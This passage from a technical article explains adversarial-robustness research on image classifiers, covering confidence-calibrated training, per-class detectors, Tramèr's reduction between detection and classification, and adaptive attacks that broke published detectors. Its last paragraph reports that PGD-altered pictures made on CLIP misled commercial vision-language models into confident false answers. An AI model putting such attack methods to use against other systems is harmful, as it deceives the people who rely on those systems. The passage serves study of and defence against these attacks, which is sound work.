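The loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ tₖ ln pₖ, where the tₖ are the target probabilities and the pₖ are the network's own. Half of each batch consists of clean pictures with their usual labels, because otherwise the network would have little reason to commit to an answer. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the target fall very steeply. With ten classes and a budget of 0.03, it looks like this:

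| Largest change | Target for the right class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 0.41 | 0.065 |
| 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.089 |
| 0.015 | 0.101 | 0.0999 |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The method should also reduce accuracy less than adversarial training does. Stutz and colleagues prove this for a toy problem with two inputs from different classes, exactly one attack budget apart. Adversarial training assigns both labels to the same point, so the network has to misclassify the rarer input. The new method trains the network only to be uncertain there, so it can classify both inputs correctly.

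### Robust error with a threshold

The usual robust error is the share of test pictures for which some allowed change produces a wrong answer. It treats a rejected picture like any other, so Stutz and colleagues adapted it. They first choose a confidence threshold τ that keeps 99% of correctly classified clean pictures. Then they calculate

RErr(τ) = W / A

Here A is the number of test pictures with at least one version, original or altered within the budget, that passes the threshold. W is the number with at least one version that passes and gets a wrong label. If 960 of 1,000 pictures have a version that passes and 480 have a mislabeled version that passes, the error is 480/960, or 50%. With τ = 0, every picture passes and the formula gives the usual robust error.

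The researchers ran seven attacks with many restarts and kept the most confident wrong answer for each picture. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with the same threshold rule for all three networks. Only the first kind of attack appeared in training. The rows for clean and corrupted pictures show the ordinary error rate among accepted pictures.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
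|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 7.4% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Maximum change 0.03 | 100% | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| Maximum change 0.06 | 100% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean distance 2 | 100% | 98.3% | 52.2% |
| Up to ten pixels | 84.7% | 72.3% | 23.0% |
| Three-pixel border | 96.7% | 79.6% | 66.1% |
| Corrupted pictures | 12.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |

The new method did much better than adversarial training against most kinds of change that it wasn't trained on, as its designers intended. It did worse against the standard attack, and doubling the maximum change defeated both methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, cut the error on the standard attack to 43.5%, though with a network about ten times as large. Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality had errors of 94.1% and 99.0% on the same attack, even though Stutz and colleagues hadn't adapted it to either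 detector.

Confidence remained a weak signal of attack on CIFAR-10. In an earlier draft, *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele reported an AUROC of 0.60 for separating clean images from attacked ones at a perturbation budget of 0.03, and 0.43 at 0.06. Ordinary networks can score close to zero under PGD because they give attacked images higher confidence than clean ones. The training corrected this reversed ranking at the smaller budget, but only to slightly better than guessing.

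In the same draft, confidence separated clean CIFAR-10 pictures from corrupted ones with an AUROC of 0.66, a little better than it separated them from attacked ones. On handwritten digits, the AUROC for corruption was 0.95. The table's error on corrupted pictures counts only accepted pictures, so it may be low partly because difficult ones were rejected. A network trained this way seems to give lower confidence to unfamiliar pictures in general, so a low score does not show whether a picture was attacked or corrupted.

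### Stronger attacks and tiny changes

In an unusually thorough evaluation by Stutz and colleagues, the best single run of any attack on SVHN produced an error of 23.6% on their network, while all the runs together produced 39.1%. For the network with adversarial training on half of each batch, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took the wider gap as a sign that their network is harder to break. It also means that each attack missed many mistakes that another one found, so there could easily be more that all of them missed.

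The starting point and the number of steps also mattered a great deal. In the earlier draft, an attack on SVHN that started from the unaltered picture produced an error of 5.0% after 200 steps and 22.8% after 2,000. Starting from a random point, it reached only 5.2% after 4,000 steps. The training makes the network's output almost uniform over much of the region, which probably explains these results, because an attack that starts there has hardly any slope to follow.

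Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, retested the method on CIFAR-10 with a stronger attack and found more mistakes. They measured robust accuracy with detection, the share of pictures that the system labels correctly when clean and either labels correctly or rejects under every allowed change. The stronger attack lowered this share from 43.7% to 27.7% for the kind of attack used in training, and from 38.2% to 8.8% for an unseen kind. Much of the method's apparent advantage on unseen attacks may therefore have come from testing it with weak attacks.

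Chen and colleagues also object to counting every rejection of an altered picture as a success. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.4, the confidence-calibrated network rejected only 1.82% of clean pictures. Yet for 99.3% of the clean pictures, it would reject some version with a change of 0.02 or less. This is unsurprising because the target confidence falls steeply. On CIFAR-10, it drops from 1 to 0.41 for a change of 0.003, which is less than one brightness level. An attacker who only wants to trigger false alarms could easily manipulate such a network.

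Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, use a second number alongside confidence instead of changing the confidence itself. They start from the probability the network gives the true class. If the network is right, this probability equals its confidence. If it is wrong with confidence above 0.5, this probability must be below 0.5. Together, the two numbers would therefore separate every right answer from every wrong one when confidence is above 0.5.

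The true class is unknown when the network is in use, so Pang and colleagues train an extra part of the network to estimate the probability that the network assigns to the true class. They report improvements on several kinds of adversarially trained network, including under adaptive attacks. But the guarantee depends on an accurate estimate, and an attacker can try to distort the estimate too.

### One detector per class

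Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, put the attack into the training of the detectors. The method trains a separate detector hₖ for each class k. The detector learns to accept clean pictures of its own class and to reject pictures of other classes, even after an attacker has altered them to raise its score:

minimise the average of max L(hₖ(x + δ), reject) over pictures of other classes, plus the average of L(hₖ(x), accept) over pictures of class k

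Yin and colleagues attack only the pictures from other classes during training. They then use the detectors in two ways. The integrated version, described earlier, pairs them with an ordinary classifier. The generative version uses only the detectors. It predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the picture if that score is low.

Yin and colleagues reported that an attacker had to change digit images by an average Euclidean distance of 5.65, and CIFAR-10 images by 1.5. The previous best figures, 3.68 and 1.1, came from Carlini and Wagner's tests of the dropout detector.

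Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless found better attacks on both versions. They cut the integrated version's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, and the generative version's from 55% to 37% with a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. The original attack on the generative version also used an inconsistent loss, because it raised the highest score among the wrong classes without comparing it with the right class's score. If the right class's detector gives 3 and the best wrong one gives 1, raising both by 4 improves the attack's loss but leaves the answer unchanged. Targeting one wrong class at a time solved this problem too.

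The generative version's 37% is lower than the robust accuracy of a network with plain adversarial training, which has no detectors. The training teaches the wrong detectors to keep their scores low under attack but doesn't teach the right detector to keep its score high, so an attacker can push that score down. Tramèr and colleagues think this may explain the low accuracy, and they suggest attacking every detector's pictures during training.

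Unlike many defences in their study, this one did not fall to zero, and they doubt that a better attack would lower its figures much further. The detectors are simple networks with no sign of masked gradients. When a picture is altered without limit to raise a detector's score, it also becomes recognisable as that detector's class, as happens with other robust networks.

### From a detector to a classifier

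Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting attacked pictures is closely linked to labelling them correctly, although rejecting them looks much easier. Anyone who has a detector that is robust up to distance d can build a classifier that is equally robust up to d/2, though it would be too slow to be practical.

Call a detector robust on a picture x if it accepts x with the right label and, for every picture within distance d of x, either gives the right label or rejects. The new classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

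1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all the pictures within d/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that picture's label.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Now suppose the detector is robust on x, and an attacker moves x by at most d/2 to get x̂. The classifier always gives the right label:

- If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ lies within d of x.
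- If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself lies within d/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The classifier therefore never has to guess.
- Whatever accepted picture x′ the search finds lies within d/2 of x̂, which lies within d/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, x′ lies within d of x, so its label is right too.

The classifier is therefore right at distance d/2 on every picture where the detector is robust at distance d, and it loses no accuracy on clean pictures. The argument resembles the standard result that a code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

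The search makes the classifier impractical. With d = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can move up to four brightness levels either way. That gives nine options per value and about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to check.

Wu and colleagues had earlier tried a similar method that a computer can run, which uses gradients to search for the most confident answer near each input. Of 9,000 attacks at a budget of 0.010, 352 changed the network's label. The search corrected 94 of those labels but made 27 of the other answers wrong. The attacks targeted the network but not the search.

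Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at distance d/2 can be turned into a detector robust at distance d. The detector rejects any input within d/2 of a picture that the classifier labels differently. If an attacker moves a picture x by up to d and the detector accepts the result, everything within d/2 of the attacked picture has the same label. The point halfway between the two pictures is within d/2 of both, so it shares the attacked picture's label. It also has the right label, because the classifier is robust around x, so the attacked picture is labelled correctly. The detector also rejects every clean picture that has a differently labelled neighbour within d/2, so its accuracy on clean pictures drops to the classifier's robust accuracy.

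Chen and colleagues extended this to detectors that must not reject tiny changes. Suppose a two-class detector must withstand changes of up to 8/255, but must label, not reject, pictures with changes of up to 2/255. Their theorem shows that a classifier robust at 5/255 is enough, compared with 4/255 if the detector may reject any change. If the detector has to label changes of up to 4/255, the requirement rises to 6/255. Rejection therefore helps less as users tolerate fewer false alarms.

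### Checking claims about detectors

The reduction gives a quick way to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. If a classifier with a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, then there must be a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 without detection. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. A claim of 90% with detection therefore means either that the detector is a breakthrough in robust classification or that the attack used to test it was too weak.

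Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than any that existed. The estimates subtract missed attacks, false alarms and ordinary mistakes from 100%, which may count some pictures twice, so the actual claims could be even stronger. These are the results for six of the detectors:

| Detector | Pictures | Budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
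|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Digits | Euclidean 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Lost lead under noise | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | Euclidean 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Principal components | ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

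The claim made for the detector in the fourth row, which measures how far noise reduces the lead, was modest and passed the test, yet an adaptive attack later evaded the detector every time. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a claim is true, although an implausible claim is still a good reason to suspect a weak attack.

The test also assumes that a very slow classifier would be no more robust than a fast one, which may be wrong. Tramèr gives a reasonable argument, though not a proof, that the assumption is likely to hold. Robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing power, since adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. The reduction uses the detector as it is and needs no further training data, so extra computation alone would have to make up for the lack of data.

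The reduction doesn't apply to some defences. It requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for an attacker's sticker doesn't. It also assumes that the detector checks each picture separately, so it doesn't cover detectors that track a user's earlier queries.

### What robustness costs

Certified defences allow the clearest comparison of classification and detection, because no attack can lower their guaranteed accuracy. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr compared a certified classifier with a certified detector from 2021 at twice the budget. The classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy at 4/255, and the detector 37% at 8/255. When both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. At similar accuracy, the difference in budget is therefore almost exactly the factor of two that the reduction predicts. The best classifier without a guarantee had about twice the certified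 classifier's robust accuracy at 4/255.

Adversarially trained classifiers have improved slowly at the usual budget. Chen and colleagues noted in 2023 that even the best reached only about 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The reduction suggests that if classifiers reach about 79% at 4/255, a detector might plausibly reach the same at 8/255. That would be a useful gain, but it would still leave about one picture in five open to attack.

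Newer detectors have not come close to that figure. The verifier in *Learning to Verify* accepted 57% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its robust accuracy with detection is roughly 40%, which is believable by Tramèr's test but lower than a good adversarially trained classifier achieves without a detector.

Most of these methods make the network less accurate on clean pictures. Stutz and colleagues measured the error on clean CIFAR-10 pictures without rejecting any for low confidence. It was 8.3% after ordinary training and 19.4% after adversarial training. Attacking only half of each training batch lowered the error to 16.6%, and the confidence-calibrated method lowered it to 10.1%.

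Training also takes far more computation. Stutz and colleagues used 40 attack steps per attacked picture, and each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Attacking every picture therefore multiplies the computation by about 41, and attacking half of them multiplies it by about 21. After training, checking confidence against a threshold adds almost no computation, whereas the method with one detector per class needs ten extra networks for CIFAR-10 and would need a thousand for ImageNet.

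Commercial vision-language models remain vulnerable to simple attacks. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered pictures using plain PGD on public CLIP models. The altered pictures also misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, which gave confident answers about things the pictures did not show.
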